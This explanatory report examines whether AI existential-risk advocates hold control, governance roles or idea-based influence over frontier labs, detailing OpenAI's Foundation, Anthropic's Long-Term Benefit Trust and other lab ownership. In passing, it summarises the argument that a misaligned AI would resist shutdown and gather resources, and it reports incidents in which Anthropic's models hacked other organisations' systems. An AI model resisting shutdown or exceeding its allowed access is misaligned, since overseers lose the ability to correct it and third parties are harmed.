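# Do advocates of AI existential-risk arguments influence frontier AI labs? Formal control, governance roles and the influence of ideas

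## What would count as influence over an AI lab?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. A few writers and philosophers developed the idea, and its adherents now include well-known scientists, wealthy donors, campaigners and the heads of several frontier labs. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. People publicly dispute how much influence believers in existential risk have over these labs, and the two most prominent claims seem to contradict each other.

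One claim is that believers in AI existential risk run the frontier labs or soon will. The Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'* reports that in September 2026 Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, accused effective altruists of trying to wrest control of AI from ordinary Americans. Effective altruism is a movement that seeks to do the most good with given resources. A Swedish explainer, Omni's *Amodeis ”sekt”*, asks how a small group of doomsday prophets gained influence over some of the world's most powerful AI companies.

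The other claim is that the labs ignore the believers. In November 2026 at least 80 researchers, executives and academics signed the "MisAnthropic" statement, which accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. One signatory, the physicist Max Tegmark, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports that he told investors Anthropic's leaders talk of extinction in public and go "pedal to the metal" in private. In a 2023 letter, his institute had asked all labs to pause training the largest models. Futurism's *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon* says that letter "pretty much did nothing", since OpenAI went on to release GPT-5.

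Sankar, Omni and Tegmark mean different things by influence. Sankar is worried about who holds power over the technology, Omni's question is about the spread of an idea, and Tegmark complains that companies don't do what campaigners ask. A lab could have a chief executive who sincerely fears that AI will kill everyone, no campaigner on its board, and a research programme that every campaigner deplores. Omni and Tegmark could both cite such a lab as proof of their views, and Sankar probably could too.

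### The argument and the people who hold it

The existential-risk argument starts from the labs' attempt to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work. Such systems could help to design better ones, so their abilities might grow faster than anyone can study them. Nobody has a reliable way to make such a system pursue the aims its makers intend, which researchers call the alignment problem. LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, conceded in September 2026 that his company did not yet have a plan to solve this problem for superintelligent systems. On this argument, a system with the wrong aims would have reason to resist shutdown and gather resources, because both help with almost any aim. If it were also more capable than its overseers, they might be unable to stop it, and there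 would be no second attempt. Critics dispute several of these steps. The computer scientist Yann LeCun denies that a machine would have any intrinsic desire to preserve itself, and others doubt that superintelligence is near. The argument does not depend on certainty. Hubinger puts the risk at more than 10 per cent within a decade, which proponents regard as intolerable for an outcome of this kind.

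Many who take the argument seriously are AI researchers with no stake in a lab. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, a commentary from the safety side, cites a survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics. By its account, over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10 per cent or more, and 72 per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority. Answering a survey does not make someone a campaigner, but Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, left Google in 2023 to warn the public.

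The rationalists are a movement that formed online around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned since the 2000s that a superintelligent machine might kill everyone. They overlap heavily with the effective altruists. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* traces that movement's history to the philosopher Peter Singer and his 1972 argument that distance does not weaken the duty to save a life. Effective altruism's early projects ranked charities and raised money to fight global poverty. Catastrophic risk later became a main cause alongside poverty and factory farming, so an effective altruist may work on malaria and have no view about AI. Much of the work on AI risk depends on grants from the movement's funders. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, supports the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped to found the Future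 of Life Institute and invested early in Anthropic.

Some campaigners want development to stop. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed an international agreement to confine AI chips to declared facilities and monitor their use, according to The Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a newsletter article hostile to these groups.

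Some lab leaders accept the argument for existential risk but still build frontier AI. Spider's Web's *Apokalipsa na własnych warunkach. Czy Dario Amodei uratuje wizerunek Doliny Krzemowej?* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. In September 2026 he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, which is much less than the campaigners want. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month, had called for a pause. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) notes that the companies' aims in raising the alarm may not match his. The term "safety community" covers the researchers, funders and campaigners who work on catastrophic risks from AI, inside and outside the labs, and they disagree about whether the labs should exist.

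### Control, governance roles and ideas

An imaginary lab, Northlight, has nine directors. A philanthropist who has warned for years about extinction from AI buys shares that carry 60 per cent of the votes. She now has control, meaning the legal power to decide a company's direction, usually by electing and removing most of its directors. If the chief executive refuses to delay a dangerous model, she can replace the board without having to persuade anybody, and the new board can replace him.

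Suppose instead that she buys nothing, and Northlight's shareholders elect a professor of AI safety to one of the nine board seats. He has a governance role, meaning a post with defined rights in a company's oversight that does not by itself amount to control. He reads the board papers, questions the executives and votes, but the other eight directors can outvote him. If five of the nine directors were such professors and always voted together, their majority would give them control of the board's decisions.

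Now suppose that Northlight's head of research reads an essay about models that could help someone make a biological weapon, and she delays a release by two months to run tests. The essay's author owns no shares, sits on no board and may never have heard of Northlight, but he has had ideological influence. This is a change in what a lab's decision-makers believe or do that comes from arguments rather than legal power. It is the hardest kind of influence to prove, because Northlight might have run the tests anyway for fear of lawsuits.

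A person can have one kind of influence over an AI lab without having the others. For example, a professor with a governance role may attend meetings for four years without changing anyone's mind, while an essay by someone with no role at the lab may lead it to change a release date.

### Legal tests of control

American law has no single threshold for control. The broadest test in common use is Rule 405 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares. The rule defines control as "the power to direct or cause the direction of the management and policies" of a company, whether through voting shares, a contract or some other means. *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control* (Laster, 2026) dates the wording to 1948. Congress had deliberately left the term open in the securities laws of the 1930s, and a 1933 House report rejected any "mathematical formula of 51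 percent".

Courts have found that people controlled companies while owning well under half of the shares. In 1938 a Delaware judge held that Charles Guth controlled the confectionery company Loft, although he probably owned about 11 per cent of it. Guth was president and chairman, and the judge doubted that more than a couple of directors would have dared to question him. In 2003 another Delaware judge found that the founder of Cysive, who held 35 per cent of the company and was its chairman and chief executive, controlled it.

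Laster, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, thinks courts should decide such cases by looking at every source of real power. But Delaware's legislature had already adopted a stricter definition of a controlling stockholder in 2025, after two rulings about Elon Musk and Tesla. A stockholder without a majority now counts as controlling only if they have at least a third of the votes and power equivalent to a majority owner's. The change matters well beyond Delaware because many large American companies incorporate there.

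The Nasdaq stock exchange defines a listed company as a "controlled company" if one person, one group or another company holds more than half of the voting power for the election of directors. A controlled company need not have some of the exchange's usual safeguards, including a board with a majority of independent directors.

Whether someone controls a company can therefore depend on the test. If Northlight's chief executive held 40 per cent of the votes, he might well control the company under Rule 405, and perhaps under Delaware's statute, but Nasdaq would not class it as a controlled company. If he held only 11 per cent, like Guth, he could have control only under Rule 405. Under the SEC's definition, even a body that owns no shares can have control if its contractual rights go far enough. Forbes estimated that Moskovitz and his wife had donated a holding of at most 0.8 per cent of Anthropic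 to a nonprofit vehicle, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. That holding may be worth billions of dollars, but on its own it falls far short of control under any of these tests.

### Whom directors serve

Directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders, so a director who comes from the safety community is not that community's delegate on the board. Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013) describes the traditional duty as maximising stockholder value. In practice, courts rarely second-guess everyday business decisions. The duty constrains directors most in a sale of control, when the Revlon doctrine, named after a court case, requires them to seek the best price. A director of an ordinary corporation who wants to shelve a profitable model for fear of human extinction therefore has to defend the decision as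 good for the company.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and its directors have more discretion. Under section 365(a) of Delaware's corporation law, as printed in Justia's *2024 Delaware Code* (2024), they must balance the stockholders' financial interests against the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and the public benefit named in its charter. Delaware has allowed the form since 2013. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen that trade on public markets or plan to, and says there is little case law on their directors' duties. The Court of Chancery settled one open question on 29 July 2026 in Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains that the court found the duty to balance incompatible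 with review under the Revlon standard, so directors of a public benefit corporation may accept a lower price to protect its purpose.

None of this gives campaigners a claim on the board. Under section 365(b), in Justia's *2018 Delaware Code* (2018), directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Only stockholders can sue over how directors balance the interests involved. According to Counsel Stack's *Delaware Statutes*, they must hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In a private company worth a trillion dollars, 2 per cent would cost $20 billion, so a stock-market listing would let many more people qualify to sue. Directors who must weigh several interests can also conclude in good faith that the public gains more from faster progress than from delay.

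### Five questions about any claimed power

Talk of "ties" and "sway" becomes easier to check when one asks the same questions each time:

1. What exactly is the power?
2. Who holds it?
3. Who appointed the holder?
4. Who can take it away?
5. Has the holder used it?

A case from September 2026 shows how these questions apply. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) presented it as the company's new overseer and objected to its links with effective altruism. By the article's own account, Anthropic had engaged METR for eight weeks, with the option of more time, to investigate four incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked into other organisations' systems. Anthropic had chosen METR and could presumably let the arrangement lapse. The article names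 no decision that METR forced or blocked. METR had access, and its findings might well change minds inside the company, but it had no vote. LBC reports that Amodei has since promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. That would be a larger power, but Anthropic could presumably still withdraw it for as long as the promise rests on the company's word alone.

eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, part of the American rules on foreign investment, defines control as power "whether or not exercised". This is sensible, because executives who know that a shareholder can dismiss them may give way before she asks. But anyone who claims that an unused power changed a decision has to show how.

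### Who counts as an advocate

Judging whether advocates hold a power first requires a rule for who counts as an advocate. A defensible rule relies on people's own words and documented roles. An existential-risk advocate is someone who has publicly argued that AI poses a serious existential risk, or who has led an organisation whose stated purpose is to reduce that risk. Friendship, marriage, a shared house or a donation is never enough on its own.

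Much of the popular writing on the subject would break this rule. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* connects the leaders of one nonprofit to effective altruism through a forum account, a conference talk in 2016, former employers and a political donation. The Blaze relies on a former housemate, a brother-in-law and some employees' years at Oxford. Such facts may help a reporter decide where to look, but they cannot establish what a person believes. Nor does a lack of such connections show that an executive is unconvinced by the argument, since he may have come to accept it on his own.

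Protos calls Amodei an effective altruist. The Standard reports that he says he is not part of the movement, though Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, is a former roommate who is now married to his sister. Under the rule, Amodei does not count as an effective altruist, because only his social circle suggests that he is one. He does count as an existential-risk advocate, because he has repeatedly said in public that AI might cause a catastrophe for humanity.

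A signature is evidence that someone accepts existential-risk arguments only if the statement they signed asserts the risk. In 2023 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so they did assert it. Signing the MisAnthropic statement doesn't imply the same belief. Its signatories include supporters of faster AI progress, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, and a person can think Anthropic untrustworthy without expecting AI to cause human extinction.

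The rule defines advocates so widely that they lead most frontier labs. It includes Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, as well as Musk, the founder of xAI, who for years spoke publicly of AI as a threat to humanity. Of the five labs, only Meta falls outside the definition, because its leaders did not sign the 2023 statement, as Mobile World Live's *Tech leaders warn of AI extinction threat* notes. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* groups people similarly, placing Anthropic's leaders and the Bay Area campaigners in two camps of a single "doomer" movement.

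A narrow definition of "advocate" would include only people who want AI development halted. Futurism lists Altman, Amodei and Musk among those who did not sign the call for a prohibition on superintelligence, and excluding them removes most of the case that advocates run the labs. Musk's status is still somewhat ambiguous because he signed the 2023 letter that asked for a pause. A strict reader might have counted him as an advocate that spring and stopped doing so once xAI was training its own models.

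## Who controls each frontier lab today?

Founders hold most of the legal power over the frontier labs. A majority of the votes belongs to Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, to Elon Musk at the company that owns xAI, and to Larry Page and Sergey Brin together at Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind. At OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, a body with a public mission chooses all or most of the directors. No campaign group, grantmaker or safety institute outside the labs can elect a majority of any lab's board.

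### OpenAI's foundation and its shareholders

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. In December 2024 its leaders proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder with charitable projects in health, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, pressed for a different arrangement. On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed a recapitalisation, which swapped the old ownership claims for ordinary shares. The business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to choose the business's directors.

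OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the Foundation's stake at closing as 26 per cent, worth about $130 billion, and that of employees and other investors as 47 per cent. Microsoft received the other 27 per cent and kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, according to Fortune (2025). This made Microsoft the largest shareholder, but it cannot appoint any directors. The Foundation's power comes from a special class of stock, called Class N. Under OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation keeps control for as long as it holds these shares, so it could sell much of its 26 per cent and still choose the board.

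OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation allows directors to be removed by either the Foundation or a two-thirds vote of the shareholders, although Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that only the Foundation could remove them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), written by critics who include a former employee, notes that the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Based on the stakes at closing and one vote per share, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would require Microsoft's votes and about 84 per cent of those held by the remaining shareholders. The Foundation would then fill the empty seats.

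The attorneys general obtained 20 concessions in exchange for not opposing the deal. The most important, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), is that OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The directors may not weigh stockholders' financial interests at all on these issues, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). On other decisions, such as what to lobby for, they balance interests, as the directors of any public benefit corporation do.

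Two state attorneys general can enforce these terms. Delaware's represents the people a nonprofit is meant to serve, which in OpenAI's case means everyone. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, OpenAI must give both offices 21 days' notice before any deal that restricts the Foundation's rights over the company. Senior executives must also be available to meet them at least every quarter. The two attorneys general therefore have more legal power over OpenAI than any safety group does.

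The deal also reduced the Foundation's control over artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI had previously reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern and excluded it from Microsoft's licence. Microsoft's rights now cover AGI, and the Foundation's control over it is limited to choosing directors and ruling on safety.

### The safety committee and the directors

The Foundation rules on safety through its Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee, Altman was a member and its job was to make recommendations to the board. He left it in September 2024, and Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The committee can now order safeguards or halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. It is less clear whether it could stop a training run, because the agreements with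 the states give it oversight of development but explicitly let it halt only releases. OpenAI has not published the 2024 document that apparently describes the committee's powers more fully.

OpenAI lists eight Foundation directors: Bret Taylor (the chair), Altman, Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. Nakasone also sits on the safety committee. He is a retired general who led the National Security Agency, according to Inside Philanthropy. In July 2026 two bankers, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined the boards of both the Foundation and OpenAI Group. In September Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the safety committee. If nobody has left, the Foundation has 11 directors, nine of whom also vote on OpenAI Group's board. Kolter and Christiano attend that board as non-voting observers.

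Christiano is an existential-risk advocate by both parts of the definition. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works to align advanced AI with human interests, and he has argued publicly that the danger is serious. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimates a 4 per cent risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within a year, and 15 per cent within three. He says the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to make the risk acceptable. He wants developers to slow down "as necessary", which is less than the halt that the narrow definition requires. His appointment also fulfilled OpenAI's promise to the states to add a second director who sat only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026. Not For Private Gain had urged OpenAI to choose someone new with relevant expertise.

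The overlap between the two boards limits the Foundation's separate power over the chief executive. In a Delaware company the board normally appoints and dismisses the chief executive, so OpenAI Group's nine voting directors, including Altman, could remove him. If they refused, the Foundation could replace them, but the same nine people hold nine of its eleven board seats. Kolter and Christiano hold the other two. If both boards decide by simple majority and each director votes the same way on both, those two votes could change the outcome only when the nine split five to four in Altman's favour. The four who wanted him gone would lose at OpenAI Group, but with Kolter and Christiano they would win six to five at the Foundation. If only three of the nine wanted him gone, they would lose on both boards.

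Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. He overlooks November 2023, when the nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman, although he was back within days. Not For Private Gain worries that if the shared directors are loyal mainly to the business, the Foundation's rights will chiefly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The group cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering such rights in early 2025 to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk. It also objects to a warrant that will give the Foundation more shares if OpenAI Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, because this could reward the Foundation for favouring speed over caution.

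A stock-market listing could strain this arrangement. OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 but had not decided when to list (Wehner 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, connects the July appointments with a possible listing in 2027. When the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment in September, it still described itself as controlling OpenAI Group. So far, the publicly visible preparations have changed the boards' membership but not the Foundation's rights.

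### The Ben & Jerry's comparison

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School argue that a body like the Foundation can defeat its own mission. The title refers to the ice-cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to let independent directors, who chose their own successors, overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli partner's licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and state pension funds sold shares (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). In 2022 Unilever gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent. Unilever later spun off its ice-cream business.

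Fried sees the same pattern in the failed attempt to remove Altman. The directors thought Altman could not be trusted to run a safe OpenAI, but their attempt ended with him staying while they and several leading safety researchers left. Fried told Gioino that the present directors are no more constrained than those of 2023. He doubts they will do "anything crazy", but a governance structure has to work for decades, and their successors may be less friendly to management. He prefers Anthropic's version, in which a large enough majority of investors can abolish the trust. He argues that trustees who know investors can dismiss them will limit how far they push the company.

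The evidence for this is thin. Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have ever had such guardians, and Anthropic's have not yet faced a real test. Gioino says Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion after the boycott began. But Unilever also warned investors about rising costs that July, and news of its unpopular bid for GSK's consumer-health business pushed the shares down again in January 2022, so the ice cream dispute cannot explain the whole loss. Gioino's article also overstates the case when it describes the current OpenAI board as Altman's own selection, because D'Angelo also sat on the board that dismissed Altman.

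Defenders of OpenAI's structure reply that its directors are now under stricter legal obligations. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, says that OpenAI has committed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security", and she can go to court if the directors neglect that commitment. OpenAI argues that the Foundation's shareholding gives it a stake in the company's growth, which ought to make a ruinous fight with investors less likely. Shareholders can also remove a third of the directors each year, which is a weak form of the check that Fried admires at Anthropic.

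Danish foundations have a longer record of controlling companies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has controlled the drug maker Novo Nordisk for decades, and in October 2025 the company's chair and six other directors stepped down over a dispute with the foundation. But the Novo Nordisk Foundation depends on the company's profits and rarely has a reason to sacrifice them, while OpenAI's foundation might have to block a lucrative model.

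None of these replies addresses how the 2023 directors lost. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the right to appoint a board gives much less control if the staff can leave. The recapitalisation did not change that. Fried also suspects that the legal terms may not last, because OpenAI could go back and ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the structure makes it hard to list at a good price.

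### Google DeepMind

Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, which has no board of its own that could overrule Alphabet. Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares ten and Class C shares none. Larry Page and Sergey Brin own most of the Class B shares, which gives them a little over half of all the votes, though neither has a majority alone. Together they can elect Alphabet's directors, who appoint its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, reports to Pichai.

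Hassabis and his co-founders had tried to avoid this position. When they sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, they made the sale conditional on an ethics board intended to oversee how Google used their most advanced technology. Musk hosted a meeting of the board at SpaceX in August 2015, and a few months later he helped found OpenAI, a direct competitor. Google never published the board's membership, and nothing on the public record suggests that the board ever restrained the company.

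DeepMind's founders then sought legal independence from Google. They told staff in 2017 that they planned to separate, and they considered a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the talks had ended without a deal. It also reported that a panel made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work. In 2023 Google merged the lab with Google Brain, its other main AI research group.

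This is a rare case in which people who took the existential-risk argument seriously asked a lab's owner for legal power. Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg, who both signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, had built the lab, and Google is unlikely to have wanted to lose them. They still did not get that power, and Alphabet can remove them from their executive jobs. Page and Brin, who hold a majority of Alphabet's shareholder votes, did not sign the statement.

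### Meta and xAI

Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta. He is its chairman and chief executive, and his high-vote shares give him about 61 per cent of the votes, although he owns around 13 per cent of the company. He can elect every director, so the board could not dismiss him without his consent. Meta describes itself as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules. Outside shareholders have repeatedly supported proposals to give every share one vote, but Zuckerberg's votes have defeated those proposals. He is not an existential-risk advocate, and in 2017 he called talk of AI doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible".

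Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada public benefit corporation and dropped that status the following year. In February 2026 SpaceX, his rocket company, bought xAI, so whoever controls SpaceX now controls the lab. According to filings from before the merger, Musk held nearly four-fifths of SpaceX's votes and less than half of its equity. *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (Dina, 2026) reported that SpaceX was due to list its shares in June 2026. Public investors who buy those shares gain a stake in xAI but little say in how Musk runs it.

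At least one believer in AI existential risk controls a frontier lab. Musk has warned since at least 2014 that AI could be humanity's greatest existential threat, which makes him an advocate under the wide definition, and his control of xAI is about as complete as company law allows. If he decided that Grok, xAI's model, was too dangerous to train further, he could stop the work without asking anyone.

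Musk's belief in the danger doesn't put xAI under the safety community's control. His votes come from the companies he founded and financed. No safety organisation helped appoint him, and none can remove or instruct him. He would have the same power over xAI if he stopped believing in the danger. Shyam Sankar accuses effective altruists, as a movement, of trying to seize control of AI, and one man's shareholding is poor evidence for that. The narrow definition excludes Musk in any case, because xAI now trains large models.

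Anthropic divides control between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to serve its mission. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters after the listing, while the Trust elects and removes a majority of the directors. Lichtenberg (2026) compares Anthropic's share classes with those of Zuckerberg and Musk in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

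### Two smaller cases

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and formerly its chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with two partners. The company aims to build a superintelligent system safely and to sell nothing before then. Sutskever, now its chief executive, signed the 2023 statement on extinction. According to Gioino, Fried and Reiter note that he did not bind the company with a body like OpenAI's foundation. The company is private and has not disclosed who holds its votes. It may well be a second lab controlled by an advocate, but confirming that would require evidence about its shares as well as his beliefs.

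DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, grew out of a hedge fund run by its founder, Liang Wenfeng. Liang owned about 84 per cent of DeepSeek, according to Chinese company records that journalists examined in early 2025, though the Chinese state has regulatory power over it that no American lab faces in the same form. In his few published interviews, Liang has talked about general intelligence and open research but has not argued that AI threatens human survival.

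### The labs compared

The table shows the position in autumn 2026 and applies both the wide and the narrow definition of an advocate.

| Lab | Who elects the directors | Who can remove the chief executive | Advocates, wide definition | Advocates, narrow definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI Group's board, which the Foundation can replace | Altman and Christiano, two of the Foundation's 11 directors | None known |
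| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority | The board | Dario Amodei, chief executive and one of seven founders who share 50.1 per cent of the general vote | None known among the founders |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders elect Alphabet's board; Page and Brin hold just over half the votes | Pichai can remove Hassabis; Alphabet's board can remove Pichai | Hassabis, who lacks control | None known |
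| Meta | Zuckerberg, with about 61 per cent of the votes | The board, which Zuckerberg elects | None known | None known |
| xAI | Musk, through his majority of SpaceX's votes | SpaceX's board, which Musk elects | Musk | None; Musk signed the 2023 pause letter but now trains large models |
| Safe Superintelligence | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Sutskever | None known |
| DeepSeek | Liang, on 2025 ownership records | Liang | None known | None known |

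## What can Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust do, and who sits on it?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose most of its directors. Anthropic's founders planned a similar body early on, and the documents for the company's Series A funding round in 2021 provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee". Lawyers and academics then helped look for weaknesses in the idea, and the trust was formed in 2023. In autumn 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it gave its seven co-founders new powers that partly offset those of the trust.

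### The 2023 design

The trust's main power comes from Class T stock, which only the trustees hold and which lets them elect directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, explain the original schedule, which they helped to draft as Anthropic's outside lawyers. The trustees would start with one of five board seats, then gain a second and a third as time passed or as the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would have this majority within four years.

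The trustees also have some lesser rights. Anthropic must tell them in advance about certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. They can ask for any information they reasonably need, although the company may refuse to protect customers' secrets or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive.

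The trust is legally a "purpose trust". Trustees usually manage a trust for particular people, but these trustees must serve Anthropic's own purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic can go to court to enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. At OpenAI, two state attorneys general have that enforcement role.

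The trustees cannot dismiss anyone who works at Anthropic. A spokesperson stressed this in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* in December 2023, shortly after OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman. But a board can dismiss a chief executive, so trustees who wanted Dario Amodei gone could elect directors willing to vote him out. Those directors would owe their duties to the company and its stockholders, and might decide to keep him. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds the same indirect route in the 2026 prospectus.

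The lawyers also let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" and said the required supermajority would rise as the trust's power grew. The trustees and the stockholders could also amend the trust together, as could the trustees and the directors until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board.

### Five classes of stock

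Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that the company filed on 26 October, describes five classes of stock:

- **Class T** belongs to the trust. It elects and removes most of the directors but has no vote on general matters and no economic rights.
- **Class F** is a single share for Founder LLC, a company that the seven co-founders own. It carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the other directors, and has no economic rights.
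- **Class E** is for employees other than the co-founders. They can vote only on certain limited matters, and the stock has no economic rights.
- **Class A** is the ordinary stock that the public can buy, with one vote per share.
- **Class N** has the same economic rights as Class A but no vote unless the law requires one. Most of its holders are Anthropic's business partners.

Each continuing co-founder has one vote inside Founder LLC. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that a majority of the seven decides how to vote the Class F share, so any four can direct 50.1 per cent of the general vote. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, would need two of the others to form a majority. Financial Express calculates that each founder will also have 1.6 per cent of the total vote through ordinary shares, so the seven will cast about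 61 per cent if they all agree.

Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), published a month before the filing, reported that the founders' special vote would last only while at least three of the seven kept a minimum number of shares. After that, the board will split into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Staggered terms slow a hostile buyer's takeover of a board.

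### The seven board seats

Anthropic's board now has seven seats, and the trust's majority depends on one that it cannot fill alone. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* sets out the division:

| Seats | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Three | The trust alone |
| Three | Stockholders generally, among whom Founder LLC has 50.1 per cent of the vote |
| One | The trust nominates, but the board's nominating committee must consent to the director's appointment or removal |

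HeadTopics expects the founders to control the nominating committee, which limits the trust. One founder, Daniela Amodei, will sit on it. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but Amodei can join because Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company". According to The Standard, Anthropic has that status because of the trust's power over the board.

If the trustees and the committee agree on a candidate for the seventh seat, the trust has its four directors out of seven. If they can't agree, the seat may stay empty and the board could split three to three. A tied vote fails, so the trust's directors could not remove the chief executive. The trustees would be in an even weaker position if the seventh director took office and then sided with the founders, because they could not remove that director without the committee's consent.

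The trust's power over the board has therefore shrunk since 2023. Under the original plan, it would have filled three of five seats on its own, and it now fills three of seven that way. In The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), Harvard law professor Jesse Fried says the changes "watered down" the trust's authority but did not fundamentally alter how the company is governed. He is right that no rival has taken over the board, since the founders can also fill at most three seats alone. If control means the power to elect and remove most of the directors, the trust and the founders are each one seat short. A deadlock would favor the founders, though, because they already run the company.

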